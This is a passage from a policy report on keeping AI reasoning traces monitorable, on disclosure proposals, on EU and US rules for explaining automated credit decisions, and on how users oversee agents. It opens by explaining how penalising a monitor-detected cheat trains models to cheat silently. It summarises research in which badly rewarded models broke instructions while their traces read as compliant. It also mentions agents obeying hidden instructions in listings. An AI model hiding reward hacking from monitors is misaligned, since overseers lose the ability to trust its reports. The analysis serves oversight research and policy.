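| Honest, fails | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Cheats and admits it | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Cheats silently | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.75 |

Without the monitor, training encourages silent cheating as much as cheating disclosed in the model's reasoning. With the monitor, training discourages only the disclosed cheating and encourages silent cheating more strongly than before. A heavier penalty would widen this gap. Training would also encourage honest work more if it succeeded more often, but developers cannot count on that when tasks are hard. The monitor would raise fewer and fewer alarms, and the developer might conclude that the model had stopped cheating.

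Newer research suggests that leaving the trace out of the scoring, as OpenAI believes it largely did with Astra, is not a sufficient remedy. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) never scored the trace, and their only change was to reward the wrong outcome.

They trained two copies of each of three open-weight models on the same tasks, rewarding one copy for doing what the prompt asked and the other for doing something else. In the simplest task, the prompt set a word limit and the second copy was rewarded only when it exceeded it. In another, the models compared pairs of answers that people had liked equally, and the second copy received a higher reward for favouring the one from Google's Gemini. In a coding task, it was rewarded for programs that passed some but not all of the tests.

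After training, the badly rewarded copies broke the instructions in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the others. Yet their traces still read as if the models were going to follow the instructions. On the word-limit task, models produced answers up to three times too long while reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. A monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of the runs in which a model broke its instructions.

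Yan and Hewitt also tested whether the monitor could tell the two copies apart. They multiplied the share of traces from the badly rewarded copies that it correctly flagged by the share of traces from the others that it correctly cleared. A coin flip would score 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The monitor averaged 0.17 across all models and tasks, and its best score was 0.34.

Their explanation is that a model mostly reasons about what is in its prompt, while training changes what it does. They therefore tried to describe the true reward in the prompt. A language model looked at high- and low-scoring runs and guessed what the reward favoured. They kept the guess that most improved an untrained model's score, then trained with that description in the prompt. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and one trace included the line "We need to produce buggy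 solution".

The flawed rewards in this experiment contradicted the instructions far more plainly than most real mistakes would, and the models were much smaller than Astra or Claude Mythos. Nobody has shown that such mistakes caused Astra's decline. Even so, the results suggest that a developer would have to look for flaws in its rewards as well as avoid shaping the trace directly in training. Deployers and users can do neither, because they see only the finished model.

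### Keeping the reasoning in text

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers not to train traces to "look nice". It also asks them to prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning, at least until other ways of inspecting a model provide as much insight. It adds that developers should publish tests of monitorability and let the results influence design. They might, for example, turn down a slight gain in ability that would make the trace much less legible.

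The recommendations on training and architecture begin with "all else equal", and the Forum accepts that other considerations may override them. Its example is process supervision, which rewards individual steps of reasoning. This may make a model safer but may require the developer to train the trace. A norm with so many exceptions does not settle difficult cases, such as a cheaper architecture that makes the model harder to monitor.

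Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a company might choose that architecture anyway. Everyone may be better off if all developers keep their models readable, but a developer that does so alone risks losing to cheaper rivals. They call the cost of keeping models readable the "monitorability tax". Voluntary agreements might be enough if this tax is low compared with the benefit to society, but if it is high, governments may have to step in, and they would need a way to verify what companies had built.

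Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that they could verify a model's opaque serial depth, which it asks companies to report. This is the length of the longest chain of computation that the model can carry out without producing a readable intermediate step. As a rough illustration, a model with 100 layers can perform about 100 steps in sequence between one word and the next. Sending the data through those layers four times would raise this to about 400, as would adding 300 layers, so the measure would also cover Raschka's point about larger models.

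A company could state its figure as a multiple of the depth of a published open-weight model. Redwood Research wants outside evaluators to confirm the figures. It argues that evaluators could do this without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a confidential way to report false claims. Companies would report figures for internal prototypes as well as released models, provided they were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Including prototypes would expose a risky design before the company had spent heavily on it.

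Depth is an incomplete measure because, as Redwood Research concedes, agents could exchange information in unreadable form while adding very little depth. Redwood also asks developers to test whether they can train a model to reason or communicate without revealing it, to let outsiders see the full results, and to publish how they would trade performance against monitorability. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, writing for Google DeepMind's institute, would put more of the burden on the company. Davies and Bearman report that Shah and Dragan want a developer that moves away from written reasoning to demonstrate that monitorability has not suffered.

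### Five disclosures and what the audit found

Davies and Bearman want every leading developer to report the same five things when it releases a model. They began with 21 possible disclosures and scored each from 1 to 5 on how informative it was, whether a method existed for measuring it, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily a developer could collect it, and how likely companies were to agree to it. They then audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026.

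| Disclosure | What the developer would provide | What the three developers disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant design details for qualified outsiders | Partial for all three |
| Naturalness | A legibility score for the traces | Partial for all three |
| Faithfulness | Results of cue, perturbation and paraphrase tests, before and after the later stages of training | Partial for all three |
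| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that escape the monitor | Partial for all three |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the trace than with actions alone | Full for all three |

Outside access matters most because nobody can check the other results without the traces. "Partial" usually meant that a company had covered only one method or subject, or had put the results in a research paper rather than in the model's safety report. Even on uplift, the companies used different tasks and measures, so nobody can use the figures to rank their models.

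Davies and Bearman partly accept this by design. They specify what companies should report but not which test to use, so that methods can improve and companies find it harder to train for a particular test. This also makes it easier for a company to pick a test its model does well on. The scores behind the list have limits too, because the first author assigned them and the second reviewed them, with no formal definition of any score between 1 and 5.

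The list also omits training pressure on the trace, the cause of the problem that Baker and colleagues described. This pressure received the top mark of 5 for informativeness but only 1 for verifiability, because outsiders cannot confirm what a company rewarded. Companies also regard such details as highly sensitive. The five disclosures could therefore show that traces were getting worse without showing that the developer's training was the cause.

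Astra is the hardest case for the proposal. OpenAI disclosed a substantial fall in monitorability, drew criticism from journalists and a United States senator, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman concede that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Deployers and researchers did learn from the disclosure that the trace had become less reliable, which they could not have established from summaries, but the decision to release the model remained with OpenAI.

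When reporting is voluntary, a company that publishes detailed evidence of a decline may invite criticism that a company with fewer tests avoids. Requiring everyone to report the same measures would reduce that disadvantage. But to stop a release, someone would also have to set a minimum standard and have the power to enforce it.

### What the law requires

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires a developer to produce a readable reasoning trace or hand one over.

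Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring legible reasoning. It will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for an EU "deployer", such as a hospital, to interpret their output and use it properly. The systems must also come with instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. This duty falls on the system's provider, often the firm that built the app, which can try to meet it through good documentation and clear outputs. To offer the reasoning as well, the provider depends on what the model's developer will release.

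Article 53 does apply to developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, including the model's architecture, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The office could therefore learn whether a model uses loops even if the company never tells the public. Developers must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. One of these firms might argue that a sharp fall in monitorability is such a limitation, but the article does not mention reasoning traces.

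The Act's additional duties for models with systemic risk depend partly on how much computation went into training. It presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that this threshold creates no obligations for inference, when a trained model answers requests and writes its traces.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, although companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safeguard but does not require signatories to adopt it.

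Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring. SB 53 does not require the five disclosures, though they would fit easily into the reports it already mandates. A developer could comply while releasing a model whose traces nobody can follow, as long as the developer followed its own framework and described the risks truthfully.

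## What do deployers owe to users and to the people affected?

An organisation that uses an AI system to make decisions about people often owes them an explanation, even if the developer has shown it none of the model's reasoning. In the EU this duty comes from the AI Act, which regulates AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulates the use of personal data. The EU's highest court has ruled twice on what the GDPR requires when a computer assesses someone's credit, and the court's reasoning applies well beyond lending.

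### Logs, oversight and notice under the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include most of those that assess a person's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. Both articles govern how the provider builds the system, so a bank or hospital that uses it, which the Act calls the "deployer", has to work with what the provider has built.

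Article 26 then requires the EU deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. When a system listed in Annex III of the Act makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that it is using the system. This notice does not have to give reasons.

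None of the three articles mentions reasoning traces. A log of times, inputs and tool calls might well satisfy Article 12 without showing why an agent turned someone down. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives a small artificial example of how much more an investigator would need. The agent in the example takes four steps, two of which don't affect the outcome. One of the other two retrieves a value that is 0 or 1 at random. The last step is a tool call that copies this value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the tool call's value.

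Say both values were 1, so the outcome was 1. To find out which step mattered, an investigator redoes one step, lets the agent continue from there, and measures the average change in the outcome. If the agent makes new random choices in the later steps, redoing the retrieval lowers the average outcome to 0.5. But redoing the useless first step also lowers it to 0.5, because the agent then repeats the retrieval, so the investigator cannot tell which of the two steps decided the outcome.

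Recording the random choices and reusing them mostly solves the problem. The useless step then shows no effect, and the retrieval still shows a drop of 0.5. The method fails in about one run in ten, when the tool call has reversed the retrieved value. Changing the retrieval then moves the two halves of the average in opposite directions, so the changes cancel out.

Mahale has not tried this on a system in real use, but the example shows that a complete list of an agent's actions may not be enough to tell which of them caused a refusal. The log would also have to record the random choices, and with a hosted model those happen on the developer's servers.

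### Did the right to an explanation move to 2027?

Article 86 goes further than the duty to give notice. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* page, it lets an affected person obtain from the EU deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must rely on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

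In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 14 and 26. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places that article in Chapter IX, and the amendments do not change its date. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates.

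| Article | Duty | Who owes it | Starting date for credit decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build automatic logging into the system | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Design the system for human oversight | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Assign overseers, keep logs, notify people | EU deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Explain an individual decision on request | EU deployer | 2 August 2026 |

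For high-risk AI in products that fall under EU safety laws, the postponed duties start on 2 August 2028.

An EU deployer could still dispute when Article 86 starts to apply. The amendments postponed most of Article 6, which contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a lender might argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. That argument looks weak, because Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list and lawmakers could easily have postponed it too. Lenders have a better argument under the revised Article 111, which applies the Act to high-risk systems that were in use before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. A private lender with an older, unchanged system could therefore claim that it owes no explanation under Article 86 at all. Courts will have to settle both points.

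If the date in the table is right, people can demand explanations 16 months before the systems must keep the logs that could support those explanations. Mahale points out this gap. An EU deployer that waits until December 2027 to start logging may have only the system's output to explain a decision from 2026.

The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides for an explanation. The GDPR usually provides for one when a computer makes the decision alone.

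### What counts as a meaningful explanation

The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Anyone subject to such a decision can ask the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use their data, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this phrase requires in February 2025.

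The ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose after an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer known as CK. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency objected that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. The score it sent her also seemed to contradict the refusal, because it indicated very good credit.

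An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, but CK then had to go to another court to have the decision enforced. That court appointed an expert to determine what information she should receive. The expert said it should include the data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

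The CJEU reasoned that people cannot properly use their GDPR rights to express their view on an automated decision and contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. The agency therefore had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used, and the complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from explaining it.

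The CJEU also suggested that the Austrian court could, for example, accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. CK would know what to check and what to dispute if she were told, for instance, that she would have received the contract had she lived at her address for three years instead of one. If the Austrian court confirmed that the score the agency sent her differed from the assessment that led to the refusal, the agency would also have to explain why.

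The CJEU did not let the agency withhold information simply by claiming trade secrecy. A controller that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

### Who must explain when the user of a score cannot?

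The credit agency owed CK an explanation even though it was the phone operator that turned her down. This built on an earlier CJEU case (2023) about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

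The GDPR's restriction applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that the term "decision" was broad enough to include calculating the score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The effect was significant because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

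The CJEU then considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally would not have the information. The CJEU avoided this problem by placing the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which had calculated the score.

Calculating such a score is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

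The ruling applies only if the lender draws "strongly" on the score. If a loan officer seriously weighs the score against other evidence, the officer may be making the decision, and the GDPR's rule on automated decisions may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output even if a person makes them, so a lender cannot avoid both duties by adding a human reviewer.

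The ruling probably does not make the developer of a general-purpose model responsible in the way SCHUFA was. SCHUFA chose its own factors and calculated scores by its own method. When a lender sends an application to a hosted model with its own instructions, the lender determines the purpose, and the developer often processes the data on the lender's behalf. The lender then owes the explanation, but the developer keeps the trace. This is close to the gap that worried the CJEU, except that the applicant has no second company to turn to. The CJEU has not yet decided a case about this kind of arrangement, and a developer that sold a ready-made credit score would be much closer to SCHUFA.

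### Why a raw trace may fail as an explanation

Neither judgment mentions reasoning traces, but a raw trace resembles the detailed step-by-step description that the CJEU rejected. If a lender sent an applicant 20,000 words of reasoning, she would have to find the passage that mattered and work out which ideas the model had later abandoned.

Even a short, readable trace could fail if it is unfaithful, because the explanation must describe what the system actually did. Copying such a trace into a letter would resemble what happened to CK, who received an account of equal weighting that did not match the assessment used to refuse her.

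Even without a trace, a deployer can produce the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested by changing one item in the person's file, running the system again and seeing whether the result changes. A trace would still help the deployer decide which items to test, and a data protection authority could compare the trace with the test results.

This method also has weaknesses. A model may answer differently each time it reads the same file, so one rerun proves little. The deployer finds only the influences it tests for, and a file of bank transactions and letters contains too many items to vary one by one.

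### Rules outside the EU

Since long before language models, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders to state the specific principal reasons for refusing credit or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, so a plausible summary of the wrong factors would fail in the United States too. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" may be enough in the United States, while an Austrian applicant could expect to learn what difference longer employment would have made.

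In 2022, the U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a circular that lenders cannot use a model so opaque that they are unable to give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it binds lenders whether or not the Bureau keeps the circular in force.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, adopted in 2025, give businesses until January 2027 to comply. They apply when a system replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. A business must notify people beforehand, generally let them opt out, and explain on request how the system used their information to reach its output, though it may withhold trade secrets. The state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal financial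 privacy law, so these rules will probably affect employers and landlords more than lenders.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, counts loan screening as a high-impact use. Companies that offer such systems must have a plan for explaining the result, the main criteria behind it and the data used to develop the system, but only as far as is technically feasible. This limit is realistic, since nobody can guarantee that a model's reasoning trace is faithful. But it could reward a company for choosing an opaque model, because the company would then have to explain less. Regulators could prevent this by asking what the company could have explained if it had chosen a more suitable system.

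Singapore and China have focused more on what agents do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe both approaches in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of priorities for AI safety research. Singapore's model framework asks organisations to define when an agent needs human approval. A high-stakes decision, an irreversible action, unusual behaviour or a limit set by the user can trigger this requirement. Refusing a loan is arguably a high-stakes decision, so a person would have to approve the refusal before the lender sent it.

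In February 2026, China's AI Industry Development Alliance issued a commitment in which major developers promise to show users an agent's full chain of actions and to flag critical operations as they happen. Flagging helps because a user cannot watch every step, and a warning before a payment is more useful than a complete record afterwards. Flagging does less for an affected person such as a loan applicant, who never sees the agent's screen. The commitment is also a promise by companies and gives such a person no right to an explanation.

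### Who should build the explanation?

The companion report sets out practical tasks for companies to make agents legible. Agent developers build an interface that lets reviewers understand the agent's planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. Deployers decide which consequential decisions the system flags to users, and how serious a decision must be to be flagged. Developers and deployers work together to agree on conventions for how agents explain their actions to users, cloud companies and other agents.

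Bengio and colleagues divide responsibility for human oversight in a similar way. Agent developers build ways for the agent to pause and ask a person for a decision, and they use evidence of its performance to judge when it needs fewer approvals. Deployers choose the form of oversight that suits their work and adjust it to how risky, complex and reversible each action is. When one agent delegates work to others, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep oversight consistent across the chain.

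This is a sensible division between a firm that sells lending software and a bank that uses it. But the "agent developer" may not be the company that developed the model. The plan includes no task for the model's developer, which would have to supply usable reasoning before the agent developer could do the work the plan assigns it.

The companion report also describes the Minimal Explanation Packet, a proposed standard for what an explanation should contain. The packet combines a summary of the agent's plan, the inputs and outputs of its tools, and indicators of whether it followed the rules it was given. It covers each stage of the work, so a reviewer can check more than the final answer. For a loan application, it might show that the agent planned to check affordability, that it retrieved the applicant's monthly income of €2,600 from the bank's database, and that it followed the rule against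 using health data.

Such a packet would be much more useful to a bank's reviewer than a bare log. The tool records are its strongest part, because they do not depend on the model's account of itself. The plan summary is weaker, since it can leave out or misstate the same things as the trace. A compliance indicator can confirm that the agent never opened a health file, but not that it ignored an illness it had inferred from pharmacy payments. The packet also lacks a statement of how different data would have changed the result, which the CJEU suggested. A deployer could add that statement from its own tests and then write a shorter version of the packet for the applicant.

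### A lender that sees only a summary

A hypothetical lender in Vienna has built a loan agent on a closed, hosted model. The agent reads an application, the applicant's bank transactions and her address, then approves or refuses the loan without human involvement. The lender receives a reasoning summary and an encrypted trace. The lender refuses one applicant, and the reason given in the summary is that her income was too irregular.

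The lender is a controller under the GDPR. Under the AI Act it is both provider and EU deployer, because it built the system and uses it under its own name. Before explaining anything, it needs a lawful basis for automating the decision, such as the applicant's explicit consent, and someone with the authority to reconsider the refusal. When she asks for the reasons, the lender should not simply send her the summary, because it does not know whether irregular income affected the result.

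It tests the explanation by running several versions of her file 200 times each. These figures are invented, but a lender could get real ones the same way.

| Version of the file | Approvals in 200 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 | 7% |
| Regular income, same yearly total | 24 | 12% |
| One missed bill removed | 30 | 15% |
| Address in a wealthier district | 148 | 74% |

The summary was misleading. Making her income regular barely helps, while a different address raises the approval rate from 7% to 74%. A letter about irregular income would lead her to collect payslips when she should be challenging the use of her address. The lender has to tell her that her address strongly influenced the result. It should also have a person decide the application again without considering her address, and check how many other applicants the agent has refused for the same reason. If the address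 stands in for ethnic origin, an honest explanation will not make the refusal lawful.

If regular income had raised the approval rate to 74% instead, the lender could write a much simpler letter. It would tell the applicant that an automated system made the decision, what kinds of data the system used, and that the same income in regular monthly payments would probably have led to approval. It would also explain how she could correct her data, give her view and ask for a person to review the decision. The letter should say "probably" because the model did not give the same answer every time.

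The lender cannot use the model's complexity, or the developer's view that the model's reasoning is secret, as grounds for refusing to explain. If the lender believes part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must submit that part to the authority or the court. If the trace is encrypted, the lender has nothing readable to submit, so its contract should require the developer to decrypt the trace when an authority or court asks for it.

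The developer should also keep the same version of the model available, or able to run again, for as long as a dispute may last, because a test on a newer model would not show how the old one treated the person's file. Six months of logs would be far too little. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, received its decision in June 2020 and waited until December 2023 for the CJEU's ruling.

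The lender's tests would be more reliable if the developer also agreed to record the settings and random choices needed to reproduce a run, and to report how often its summaries name an item that demonstrably changed the answer.

The lender may have little bargaining power over a large developer, but the AI Act should strengthen its position. From December 2027, Article 25 will require the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including models, to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The European Union's July 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Article 25 does not mention traces, so the lender would have to show that it needs them, or at least the ability to rerun old decisions.

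If the developer will not agree, the lender can give the model a smaller job. The model could extract income and debts from the documents, a person could check the figures, and the lender could use a simple published rule to approve or refuse the loan. The lender could then explain each refusal from the figures and the rule, without needing the model's reasoning.

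## What can users be asked to check, and which limits on action relieve them?

When a deployer cannot vouch for an agent's reasoning, it protects users better by limiting what the agent can do than by leaving the checking to them. Users should be asked to check only the few things they can judge. In experiments where people were shown reasoning traces, they missed many errors, and when agents asked people for permission before each step, they approved nearly everything.

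### Does reading a trace help people catch errors?

A good display makes a trace easier to follow. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a program in which a second language model sorts a trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and summarises each one. Readers can open any phase to see the original text. The researchers tested it on 18 people, 11 of them from computer science and engineering. Each person studied three traces from DeepSeek's R1 model, one as plain text, one as a set of blocks and one as a timeline. The traces dealt with a simple sum, a logic puzzle and a question about a medieval war, in which 88% of the steps refined or rechecked the answer.

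Participants described the model's strategy better with either display than with plain text, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1. They also rated the timeline easier to use than plain text, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the new displays. One participant admitted to giving up on raw traces, so a better layout may at least get people to read them.

But the displays did not help people judge whether the model's answer was right. With plain text, 17 of 18 people judged correctly, as did 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The questions were easy enough that nearly everyone could check the answers without help, so the study cannot show whether the displays would help with harder ones.

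In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that readers could not easily check. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight science and mathematics problems each from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, along with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly accepted or rejected an answer. The researchers split them into five groups of 25, which saw different explanations.

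| What the group saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones, so their overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.4%. This result is more favourable to traces than the study's conclusion that they persuade people without informing them. But people who saw the trace did not get better at catching mistakes, which is the main reason to ask users to check. The group that saw arguments on both sides was best at catching them, though each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of seven percentage points could be due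 to chance.

Participants judged the model's answers less accurately when they found the trace useful for understanding how the model had reached them. They accepted 87% of these answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not find the trace useful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly.

Other small studies have found mixed results on whether explanations help. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how much to trust someone or something, with and without a model's explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. Such a gain depends on how often the model is right, because people who follow a reliable model will score better without checking anything. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), explanations did not significantly change how much people trusted a model's plans.

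### Which errors do readers miss?

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to read an AI model's verdict on a moral situation, together with its reasoning. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and damaged the rest by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69% of readers spotted a contradiction and 66% an invented detail, but only 39% noticed a missing step. Since 15.5% also reported an error in sound reasoning, some of those who flagged a missing step may have been guessing.

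Readers who agreed with the verdict trusted the system more and found fewer errors. Confident wording also made them less likely to notice errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the system. Every participant saw some reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether people would have judged better or worse without it.

The weakness with missing steps matters because unfaithful traces often mislead by omission, as the thyroid traces did about the patient's sex. To catch that, a user would have to notice that a reason was missing from text that otherwise made sense. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common error in reasoning that models produce on their own.

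Even careful readers may misunderstand how a trace led to an answer. For *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence at a time from a model's traces for simple mathematics problems and had the model continue, to see whether a later sentence changed. They then showed 80 university graduates four earlier sentences and asked which of them, if deleted, would change the later sentence. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Neither education nor experience with AI made a difference.

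In one of the problems, a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence changed only when the researchers removed "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the obvious choice is the sentence that repeats the figures from the problem.

A user can spot a mistake in arithmetic without knowing which parts of a trace influenced the result. But a doctor who uses a trace to tell a patient why a system made its recommendation does need to know that, and these participants could barely tell.

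### Do people read what they approve?

Each permission request requires the user to judge only one action, which seems easier, but an agent may make hundreds of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to use the agent without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once testers had seen 50 or more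 requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change, an automated check that is now the default on most of its plans. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if real users were three times as careful as the testers, they would approve about 59% of the dangerous commands.

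People seem to take more care over plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some may prefer another approach, but users can also compare a plan with what they wanted, which few people can do with a line of code.

Experienced users rely less on approvals and interrupt more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Newer users interrupted the agent during 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users during about 9%.

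Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening when needed. Experienced users may also have been giving it harder tasks, which would need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical information or correct the agent, which suggests many users were improving its work more than preventing harm.

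Human involvement also falls as tasks become harder. When other companies' agents used Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. These estimates are generous because Claude, which made them, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic advises lawmakers not to require approval of every action. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its experiment gives a good reason for the advice, since the testers became less careful as they received more requests.

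NIST, the US standards institute, sought better methods through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a consultation that ran until March. In reply, CRA (2026), an association of computing researchers, asked NIST to turn the phrase "human-in-the-loop" into testable practices. For coding agents, these would include named people with defined responsibilities, fixed points at which someone must approve the work, and criteria for deciding whether oversight is adequate. A deployer could test its own approval screen much as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a harmless but obviously wrong request and counting how many users refuse it.

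Leaving the agent to decide when it needs approval is risky. Princeton's *RFC AI Agent Security*, another reply to NIST, draws on more than 500 test runs with 14 leading models and concludes that agents cannot tell when they are likely to fail. Anthropic found that its coding agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so an agent's own questions can help, but only as a supplement to fixed rules about which actions need approval.

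### One purchase, with less to check

Suppose Marta, who lives in Spain, asks a shopping agent for a used laptop that costs no more than €400 and will arrive by Friday. The agent searches an online marketplace where shops and private individuals sell. It opens nine of the 62 listings it finds, writes to two sellers, chooses a laptop and pays. It might take 40 actions, counting every page it opens and button it presses. If Marta had to approve all 40, she would probably stop reading long before the payment.

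The deployer can start by giving the agent narrow permissions. Security engineers call this least privilege, and Bengio and colleagues put it first among their ten principles for managing agents. Marta's agent needs access to the marketplace, her delivery address and a way to make one payment before Friday, but not her email account or saved bank cards.

A spending limit written only into the agent's instructions is weak, because the model may overlook it or follow hidden instructions in a listing to spend more. The deployer should therefore get a single-use card number with a €400 limit from a bank or payment company, which will then decline any payment above that amount, whatever the model's reasoning. The limit must also cover the agent's total spending, since ten purchases of €400 would each stay within a per-purchase limit but together cost Marta €4,000.

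Narrow permissions take effort to set up. Anthropic notes that someone has to configure each new capability in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent's tools can reach. Permissions also do not prevent an agent from misusing the access it needs. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing US government definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. For example, Marta's agent could buy a broken laptop for €390 without anyone breaking into a system.

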